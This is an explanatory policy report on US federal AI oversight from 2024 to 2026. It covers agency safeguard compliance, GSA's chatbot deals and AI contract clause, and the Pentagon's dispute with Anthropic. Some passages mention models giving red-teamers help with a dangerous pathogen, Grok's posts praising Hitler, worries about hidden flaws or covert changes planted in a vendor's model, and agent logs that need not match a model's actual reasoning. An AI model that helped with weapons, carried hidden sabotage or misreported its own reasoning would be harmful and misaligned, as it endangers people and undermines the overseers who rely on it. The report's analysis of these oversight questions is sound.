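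Hysen also decided that 27 uses on OMB's presumed list did not meet the definition. One was the software that CBP's surveillance towers use to detect people near the border. Hysen reasoned that agents review every alert before acting, so the software is not a principal basis for their actions. Just Security objected that the towers' purpose is to start a chain of events that ends with agents detaining people. Hysen's reading is defensible under the memo's wording, but it would exempt many systems that determine whom officials look at first. He nevertheless told CBP to apply the safeguards to the towers by February 2025.

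### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies responded to the Trump administration's deadline with a mixture of compliance, relabeling and silence. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their updated inventories.

| Agency | Reported outcome in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had applied every safeguard and had paused or ended any use that fell short; it listed one high-impact use |
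| VA | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed |
| State | Retired one use that had been a pilot; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had one deployed use that did not yet meet all the requirements; relabeled another as not high-impact |
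| Energy | Relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| DHS, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not answer FedScoop |

Relabeling was sometimes reasonable. The Energy Department's two uses included Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, which is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But relabeling a use removes the agency's duty to apply safeguards, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the safeguards.

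Waivers were rare. FedScoop described the Department of Energy as one of the only agencies using one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from documents. The department had waived the tool's independent review, although it didn't need a waiver because it had labeled the tool "not high-impact".

Officials more often decided that a use did not need the safeguards than waived them, though commenters on the draft of M-24-10 had argued over waivers. The 2025 inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, according to FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, who had contributed to the Biden rules, told the publication that the "principal basis" wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

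DHS made many of these determinations. Its inventory, published in January 2026, listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The second group included ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers extract information from records. DHS said ELITE's output was limited to address data.

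The same inventory showed that ICE was already using a high-impact tool without several required safeguards. Mobile Fortify, an app that checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records, had been in use since May 2025. ICE had not finished its impact assessment or its monitoring protocols, and had not set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. M-24-10 would have required the impact assessment before ICE began using the app, but OMB had replaced that memo a month earlier, and the new memo's deadline was almost a year away.

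DHS did not update its inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the update generally filled in the missing safeguard information but did not show whether the safeguards had been in place since April. ICE moved a license plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the safeguards. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". CBP downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had published.

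### Generative AI and the quality of the reports

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the best early count of generative AI uses. GAO checked the AI inventories of 11 agencies for duplicates and missing entries, and asked each agency which uses involved generative AI. Generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses at those agencies rose from 571 to 1,110. But agencies were still planning, buying or developing 159 of the 282. Sixty-one percent of the generative uses supported internal work such as writing and finding information.

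Later inventories don't reliably show how many employees use chatbots, because for 2025 OMB let agencies certify common commercial products together instead of listing each use, unless the use was high-impact. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said in 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

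The inventories had problems well before the change of administration. In an earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 add required information to their inventories and align the data with federal guidance. The Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026, and its officials could not explain why, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In March 2025, the agency paused all its AI use to review it against new executive orders. A year later, the pause still applied to everything except seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

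Other agencies reported too much. Brookings interviewed 11 current and former federal employees and reviewed the inventories, and found that some offices had listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses, sometimes more than once.

Even a complete entry may contain little information. The 2024 inventory used the same text for every CBP use that needed safeguards and had no extension. It said that CBP had identified and mitigated the risks but that the details might be sensitive. One of these uses was CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers. The app's critics included DHS's inspector general, and Just Security noted that DHS had already published extensive details about the app's AI in a privacy assessment. VA explained its protections for veterans in 2024 but published less detail in 2025. Friedler told FedScoop that VA might still be taking the same care, but she now had much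 less confidence in it.

### One system under both sets of rules

ICE's Hurricane Score is one of the few systems with a public record from both administrations. ICE developed the model itself and began using it in February 2019 in Alternatives to Detention, a program that monitors people while their immigration cases are pending. Nearly 200,000 people were enrolled in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024). ICE trained the model on closed cases and used it to score each person from 1 to 5, with higher scores indicating a greater estimated risk of absconding. Officers could consider the score when deciding how closely to monitor someone.

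Although the score was only one of many factors in officers' decisions, Hysen classified it as rights-impacting, so it needed M-24-10's safeguards. During the review, Hysen's team found that ICE had not tested the model enough for bias. The team and ICE then compared the scores with who had absconded and checked whether accuracy differed meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. They found no demographic bias, and Hysen approved the system.

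This is one of the clearest public examples of the rules causing an agency to run a test it had neglected. However, Hysen's account does not include the error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how good the test was. A model can also be equally inaccurate for every group, and Just Security pointed out that the published review did not address the risk of giving high scores to people unlikely to abscond.

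The review also shows how the definition of AI affected which programs M-24-10 covered. ICE used another program, the Risk Classification Assessment, to recommend whether to detain people after arrest. Hysen concluded that it only applied rules written by people, so M-24-10 did not cover it. The Hurricane Score did not recommend detention, but it had to meet every requirement because it had learned from data.

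DHS classified the *Hurricane Score* as high-impact under M-25-21. In its 2025 inventory entry for the score, the department answered "yes" on testing, the impact assessment and monitoring, and named the chief AI officer as the independent reviewer. It said that a fail-safe was not applicable and that people could not appeal. For the latter, it selected a standard answer that cites "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" without specifying which. The entry contains no test results.

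By July 2026, ICE had retired the Hurricane Score. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop she guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as the agency intended. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions before publication, and it is not publicly known whether the safeguards contributed to the decision.

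## Bulk deals and a standard AI contract clause, August 2025 to November 2026

Chatbots spread quickly through federal agencies partly because the GSA offered the leading ones for a dollar or less from August 2025. A standard contract clause for buying them followed more than a year later. The clause lets the government test the models and requires vendors to report changes that weaken the models' safeguards.

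### Chatbots for a dollar

Agencies can order many products through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts with pre-negotiated prices and terms. Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reports that GSA announced the addition of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to the schedule one day before it announced the $1 price for ChatGPT. GSA had negotiated that price under OneGov, its program for bargaining with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. Similar deals followed within weeks.

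| Product | Announced in 2025 | Price | Length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | August 6 | $1 per agency | One year | Executive branch |
| Anthropic's Claude | August 12 | $1 per agency | One year | All three branches |
| Google's Gemini for Government | August 21 | 47 cents per agency | Through 2026 | Federal agencies |
| Microsoft's Copilot | September 2 | Free | Up to one year | Agencies with Microsoft's top government license |
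| Meta's Llama | September 22 | Free | No fixed term | Federal agencies |
| xAI's Grok | September 25 | 42 cents per agency | 18 months | Federal agencies |

OpenAI also offered introductory training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds*. In announcing its agreement with xAI, GSA called Grok the last frontier model to join its AI offerings.

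A GSA spokesperson said ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost $191 per user per year on the schedule (Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). At that price, the department in the earlier examples would pay $7.64 million a year for its 40,000 staff, compared with $1 under the OneGov deal.

A $1 price also weakens the government's usual means of enforcing a contract, because withholding a dollar puts little pressure on a vendor. An agency can still stop using the product, but that becomes harder as more of its staff rely on it.

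The nearly free period was temporary. In September 2026, GSA announced a new 27-month agreement with OpenAI, starting October 1. Agencies now pay for what they use at half OpenAI's normal rates, with no access fee or minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. GSA's acting head of purchasing, Laura Stanton, said the first deals had let agencies try the technology before committing to a long acquisition. The first deals also gave OpenAI a year to build a user base before charging for use.

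GSA credits OneGov's AI agreements with saving $1.4 billion and widening access for about 3.5 million federal employees. The savings come to about $400 per employee, or roughly two years of ChatGPT Enterprise at the old price. If GSA measured the savings against list prices, the figure is too high, because many agencies would not have bought so many licenses at full price.

### USAi and faster security approval

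In August 2025, GSA launched USAi.gov, a platform where agencies could try models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at no charge. Staff could use the models through a chat window, and programmers could connect them to other software. This let agencies compare models on their own work before choosing one, which M-25-22 would soon require where practicable.

Security approval was a second obstacle to adoption. Before an agency can use a cloud service, it normally has to pass a review under FedRAMP, a government-wide program that GSA runs. Reviews often took a year or more. In August 2025, GSA said that AI services for everyday use by federal staff would get priority in "20x", a new, more automated form of the review. FedRAMP examines how a service protects data and controls access. Like the Pentagon's Impact Level 5, it does not test whether a model gives accurate answers or helps people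 do harm.

### What GSA checked before listing Grok

All six agreements fell in the gap between OMB's old and new purchasing rules. When GSA listed the first three products, it said it was looking for models that were truthful, accurate, transparent and free of ideological bias. It does not appear to have published test results for any of them.

Grok was the hardest case because it had posted praise of Hitler that July. Wired reported in August that GSA had planned to announce xAI alongside the other companies but dropped it after those posts, and that the White House then told GSA to bring it back. Advocacy groups, including Hickok's, asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use. OMB had the authority to apply the neutrality order across the government.

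GSA's public answer was that it liked competition, which explains why it wanted another supplier but not how it had judged this one. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, had also raised concerns about Grok's safety with White House officials.

### Three versions of one clause

A standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, gave GSA a chance to set conditions for all of these products at once. Holland & Knight (2026) dates the first draft to January 2026. GSA published a fuller draft on March 6, shortly after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in a dispute over permitted uses. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents the March draft as a result of that dispute. But work on the clause had begun earlier, and it is unclear whether the January draft already covered permitted uses.

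GSA gave companies two weeks to comment on the March draft, then extended the deadline to April 3 after they asked for more time, FedScoop reported. It published a second draft in the Federal Register on June 17 and took comments until August 3. GSA issued the final text on September 28 in memo RGO-2026-01. The text was a class deviation, so contracting officers could use it at once and had to use it from October 19.

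The June column below relies on summaries by law firms and trade publications.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI, including AI that contractors use in their own work | Language models that process government data; AI embedded in common commercial products excluded | Purchased language models, including document and office tools with AI as a material feature |
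| Permitted use | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Broad license withdrawn | Clause overrides conflicting vendor terms |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to meet both Unbiased AI Principles | Principles kept | "Reasonable efforts" at factual and objective answers |
| Government testing | Any time, with the government's own benchmarks | No reported change | Same right; vendor makes "best efforts" to provide tools |
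| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, with notice and time to fix the breach first | At most 25 percent of the order |
| Government data | Government owns inputs and outputs; no training on them | Same, with protection for the vendor's existing data | Adds protection for information about how the government uses the model |
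| Foreign and open models | Foreign AI banned, including components | Vendor must reduce the risk of foreign control | Partial exception for fully open models and open-source components |

### Permitted use

GSA's full March text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Vendors could therefore have kept refusals a model had learned in training, but would have had to remove those that came from a separate filter or their usage policies.

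This fit badly with another paragraph of the same draft, which required vendors to report any change that reduced a system's safety guardrails. A vendor that switched off a filter to comply with the license might have had to report the change as a loss of safety.

By default, developers would have lost much of their control over how the government used their models, though an agency and a vendor could agree on different license terms for a particular order. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warned that the March draft as a whole would undermine its own objectives and Trump's wider AI policy.

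GSA withdrew the sweeping license in June, one of several new protections for contractors listed in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). FedScoop's account of the later changes does not mention the license returning. The final clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). For example, a vendor could not use a ban on automated testing to stop the government from running benchmarks. But without the license, a usage policy that forbids a particular application may not conflict with the clause.

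### From neutrality to "reasonable efforts"

In March, GSA copied the two Unbiased AI Principles from Trump's 2025 order almost word for word, including the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. The June draft kept the principles, which drew much of the criticism that summer. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), the trade association asked GSA to clarify them. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

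In the final clause, GSA cut the two principles and the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions and gives priority to "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". This duty applies to the vendor's conduct, so a developer that tests for invented facts and works to reduce them can comply even if its model still makes some up. BSA, the software trade group, had asked for nearly the same wording.

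As Will quotes it, the sentence ends with "and must acknowledge uncertainty", a requirement that "reasonable efforts" does not qualify. Read literally, this gives the contractor an absolute duty to acknowledge uncertainty, though GSA presumably meant that models should indicate when their answers are uncertain.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought they showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement was, both technically and as a contract term. She added that GSA could go only so far because the president's order still applies. That order requires every new language model contract to include compliance with the principles, so an agency that buys through GSA may have to add the missing terms itself.

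The clause no longer lists the principles, but contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods related to them on request. The government can also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she could not interpret with confidence. She supports testing for bias but fears that officials could call content "ideological" to reject a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause left officials some room to pressure a vendor into acting, though less than the earlier drafts did.

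The cap on decommissioning costs also reduces that pressure. The department could recover at most 25 cents on a $1 order and $1.91 million on a $7.64 million order. Even the larger amount is less than the $2.4 million that one hour of retraining for each of its staff would cost in the earlier example.

### Testing, suspension and notice of changes

The government may run automated tests at any time for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors" that it chooses. It can test the product as configured for its own users. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, considers this better than a demonstration on a separate copy of the model, which might behave differently. The copy might, for example, lack a system prompt like the one xAI blamed for Grok's posts.

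Under the March draft, the government owned its benchmarks and test data and did not have to show them to the vendor. GSA gave officials the right to run tests, but no agency has to, and an agency without skilled staff may never do so.

The final text strengthened the government's right to suspend use. Under the two drafts, an agency could suspend a system until the vendor resolved its performance issues. The government can now suspend use "at any time", without first showing that something is wrong. Under OpenAI's new pricing, an agency that stops using the chatbot also stops paying for it.

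Vendors must report a material change within seven calendar days of identifying it if the change increases bias in a model's outputs, weakens its guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes it less accurate or less capable. According to Zava, the notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it, and any negative effects the vendor found. Agencies will usually get this notice after the change has gone live, because the seven days start only once the vendor has identified the problem.

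When a vendor plans to replace a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. The department in the earlier example could run its 500 test letters through both versions during that time and find that the error rate would rise from 2 to 5 percent. It could then press for corrections before the switch or suspend use afterwards, but Zava describes no right to keep the old version.

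The protection is weaker when an agency buys from a reseller. If the developer decides to retire a model, the reseller only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

GSA also wrote terms for agents, which may search databases and pass work between several models before they answer. The vendor must provide a summary of the steps the system records, including the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. In March, GSA had wanted a rationale for each decision about which model to use. The final clause covers only what the system performs and records, and in it GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The warning is sensible because a model's account of its work can be plausible without matching how it reached its answer.

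### Data, subcontractors and open models

The rules on data changed least between drafts. The government owns what its staff type in and what the model produces, and vendors may not use either to train models for other customers. M-25-22 had allowed such training with the agency's consent. Zava notes that when a contract ends, the vendor must delete the government's data and anything it built from that data, including the weights of any model it fine-tuned for the agency, and document the deletion.

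Tillipman's main contribution was a proposal at GSA's listening session in July to protect information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how the government works, even if no single record would reveal it. GSA adopted nearly the same test under the name "government usage context". For example, if a trade agency asked a chatbot 3,000 questions about one country's steel exports in a week, a log showing only the topics and the number of questions could reveal an investigation.

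GSA's March proposal would have made the contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed an AI system in its supply chain. The June draft assigned duties to four roles, as listed by PubKGroup: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Nvidia objected that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". In the final clause, GSA limited the duties to subcontractors that handle government data. The duties therefore mostly don't apply to a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers and that never sees the government's data.

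The March draft's ban on foreign AI went much further than OMB's preference for American products. It covered any component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. Because programmers around the world contribute to open-source software, few AI products could have fully met that standard.

GSA replaced the ban in June with duties to reduce the risk of foreign control. Technology companies then complained that the draft might still exclude open-source AI, according to Will. In response, GSA distinguished in the final clause between

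- fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public;
- open-weight models, which publish the weights but not the code and data behind them; and
- open components, meaning open-source software that forms part of an AI system.

Contractors do not have to pass the rules on foreign origin and control down to suppliers of fully open models or open components. This exception does not cover open-weight models, partly for security reasons, since outsiders can look for planted flaws in public data and code but find them much harder to detect from the weights alone. Few leading models qualify for the exception. Most well-known downloadable models, including Meta's Llama, count as open-weight because their developers keep the training data private.

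### How much of M-24-18 came back

The seven-day notice partly restores the vendor incident reporting that agencies lost in April 2025. M-24-18 had required agencies, where practicable, to make vendors report serious AI incidents and malfunctions, normally within 72 hours, if the AI affected rights or safety. Suppose again that a vendor's engineers conclude at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an update has made the department's chatbot misread dates. Under M-24-18, the vendor would normally have had until Thursday morning to report the problem. Under GSA's clause, it has until the following Monday, but it must report even if the department uses the chatbot only for routine letters.

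GSA's notice duty is also narrower because it covers only changes. The earlier vendor's model gave red-teamers useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 3 of 200 attempts. If an update raises that to 12 of 200, the vendor has probably weakened its guardrails and must report it. The duty does not cover a flaw that the model had from the beginning but that the vendor discovers a year later.

The 72-hour deadlines in GSA's own texts do not necessarily apply when a model starts giving dangerous advice. The deadline in the March text applied to incidents as federal information security law defines them, such as a breach that exposes data. Wiley reports that the final clause gives contractors 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause.

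GSA went further than the Biden administration on model updates. Young had only asked agencies to consider terms on new model versions, and only for riskier uses. GSA put notice and overlapping access in a standard clause, so agencies get both by default. M-25-22 had already kept and widened the older requirement for government testing, so GSA did not really restore that right. It added wording that contracting officers can copy.

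GSA does not appear to have restored M-24-18's terms on general-purpose models. Its March draft let the government request existing documents, such as system cards and lists of known biases and limitations, but did not ask for red-teaming results or for marking of AI-generated images. Published accounts of the final clause do not mention either. An agency that wants to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon must run its own tests, hope that the system card covers the subject, or negotiate a further term.

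### Industry's remaining objections

Contractors told Nextgov in July that the June draft was better but still needed reform (Robles 2026, *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). GSA received more than 75 comments that summer. It did not plan to publish a line-by-line list of changes, so commenters have to compare the texts to see whether their comments led to changes. GSA also confirmed that the clause does not cover tools a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

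The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the improvements but said several terms could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. That risk is greatest for small companies, which may not have staff to track subcontractors, preserve logs and provide testing tools. Large developers can spread the cost of this work over many agencies.

### Entry into the main schedule

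The clause had to be added to the Multiple Award Schedule to affect most chatbot purchases through GSA. Schedule contracts can last many years, and GSA updates them in batches called refreshes. GSA first planned to include the clause in Refresh 31 in spring 2026, then moved it to Refresh 32 when it extended the comment period. In October, it scheduled the final text for Refresh 34, on November 6, 2026.

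It is unclear whether that refresh went out on time. Even if it did, companies already on the schedule would not have been bound immediately, because they have 60 days to accept such a modification, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. They would have had until January 5, 2027.

OpenAI's new agreement includes GSA's AI terms and conditions, though GSA's announcement does not specify which version. xAI's agreement predates the final clause by a year and runs until March 2027. GSA let contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so agencies could be using Grok without the seven-day notice until that agreement ends. The clause will remain in effect until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, for which GSA has not set a date.

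## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic, which held one of the four July 2025 awards, refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with its Claude models. By early March, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

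### The "any lawful use" requirement

This permitted-use condition stops vendors from forbidding lawful uses. Hegseth presented the change as a correction to the Pentagon's responsible AI policy, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The fullest public account of what followed is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on both sides' emails and sworn statements.

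A contract that allows any lawful use could come to permit more uses after the vendor signs it, because the Pentagon writes some of the relevant rules itself. For example, a later secretary could loosen the department's directive on autonomy in weapons.

The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for such a term since fall 2025, when the two began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Hegseth's strategy made the term a requirement for all vendors.

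### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The company told the court that the policy had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

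Other accounts word the limits differently. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes the second limit as a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". In the introduction to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court refers to "lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance". Omitting the word "mass" makes the surveillance limit sound broader than it was. A ban on all domestic surveillance would stop investigators from using Claude to follow one American suspect under a warrant, which is not mass surveillance.

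Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. That objection would weaken as models improved. Its objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

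For example, suppose an agency lawfully buys location records for 10 million phones. If an analyst needed an hour to work out each person's habits and contacts, it would take 5,000 analysts a year to get through the whole set. The amount of work involved protects most people, even where no law does. A model that could process all the records in a week would remove that protection without anyone breaking the law.

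Both limits were part of a written policy that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The company could not see what the military typed into Claude, so if an official had used it for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

### The negotiation as each side describes it

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Anthropic described its role as that of a supplier explaining the limits of its product. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the proposed guardrails came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the military. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it and Anthropic could not agree.

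By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the company's two lines. He called this "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic may have meant the exception as a concession, but a commander could reasonably object to having to call a private company during an attack.

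Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's competence, and no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection. Michael's third complaint was about publicity, as Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers were reporting on the talks.

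Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to keep using and the second treats it as essential.

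Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The government's measures

On the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline had passed, Trump posted an order for every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

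Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday, March 2, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received two letters on March 4, each based on a different statute, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks.

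Michael kept negotiating. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On the first day, the GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi and said it stood with the president in "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, including work the company did as a subcontractor. Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal followed within days, although none of the agencies named here had reported a security problem with Claude.

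The measures also affected companies that had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Lin suspended most of the measures on March 26, so the estimate was never fully tested.

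### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military work hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, and published parts of the contract the next day. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added a term barring the models' intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans.

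The weapons limit adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules because it applies only where those rules require human control. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. The surveillance term is broader, though the word "intentionally" could exempt data about Americans that analysts collect while looking for something else.

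OpenAI also kept some technical control. It runs the models in the cloud, chooses its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was writing about a direct competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. OpenAI may have the stronger position in one respect, because a developer that runs its own filters could in principle block a request, whereas Anthropic could only point to a contract. The size of this advantage depends on whether OpenAI may use the filters to refuse a lawful order, which the published excerpts do not make clear.

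In April, The Information reported that Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose" as the standard for classified work. The contract reportedly states that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. This statement of intent is much weaker than a prohibition. xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems in February and has not announced any limits of its own.

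| Company | Lawful-use term | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Company's means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | Both uses prohibited, even if lawful | Contract only |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Intentional domestic surveillance barred; human control of weapons where existing rules require it | Contract, safety filters, cleared staff |
| Google | Accepted, by press accounts | Statement that the model is not intended for either use without oversight | No veto over lawful decisions |
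| xAI | Accepted | None made public | None made public |

The three companies have not released their full contracts, so the table may omit safeguards.

### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 applies to the Pentagon, and companies can challenge its use in a federal trial court. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is available to agencies generally, and companies must bring challenges to its use directly to the D.C. Circuit.

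| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026, by Judge Lin | September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's post, and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Source of the risk, in the statute | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
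| Free speech | Government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | Pentagon acted on a refused contract term |
| Due process | Violated, because Anthropic had no prior notice | Satisfied by prompt notice and a later chance to respond |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | Anthropic lost |

#### The California ruling

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. In his memo, Michael attributed the rise in risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", while Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology. The timing also supported her finding, since the measures came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

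The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. The government had also told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that, given this fear, accepting the "any lawful use" term would not have protected the company.

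Lin also examined whether Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a battle, as Michael's memo had warned it might. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. It can only supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that any vendor of opaque software poses this risk, and that only Anthropic's public criticism distinguished it from the others.

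She read "adversary" and "subvert" in the statute as referring to covert acts such as planting malicious code, not to a company openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract.

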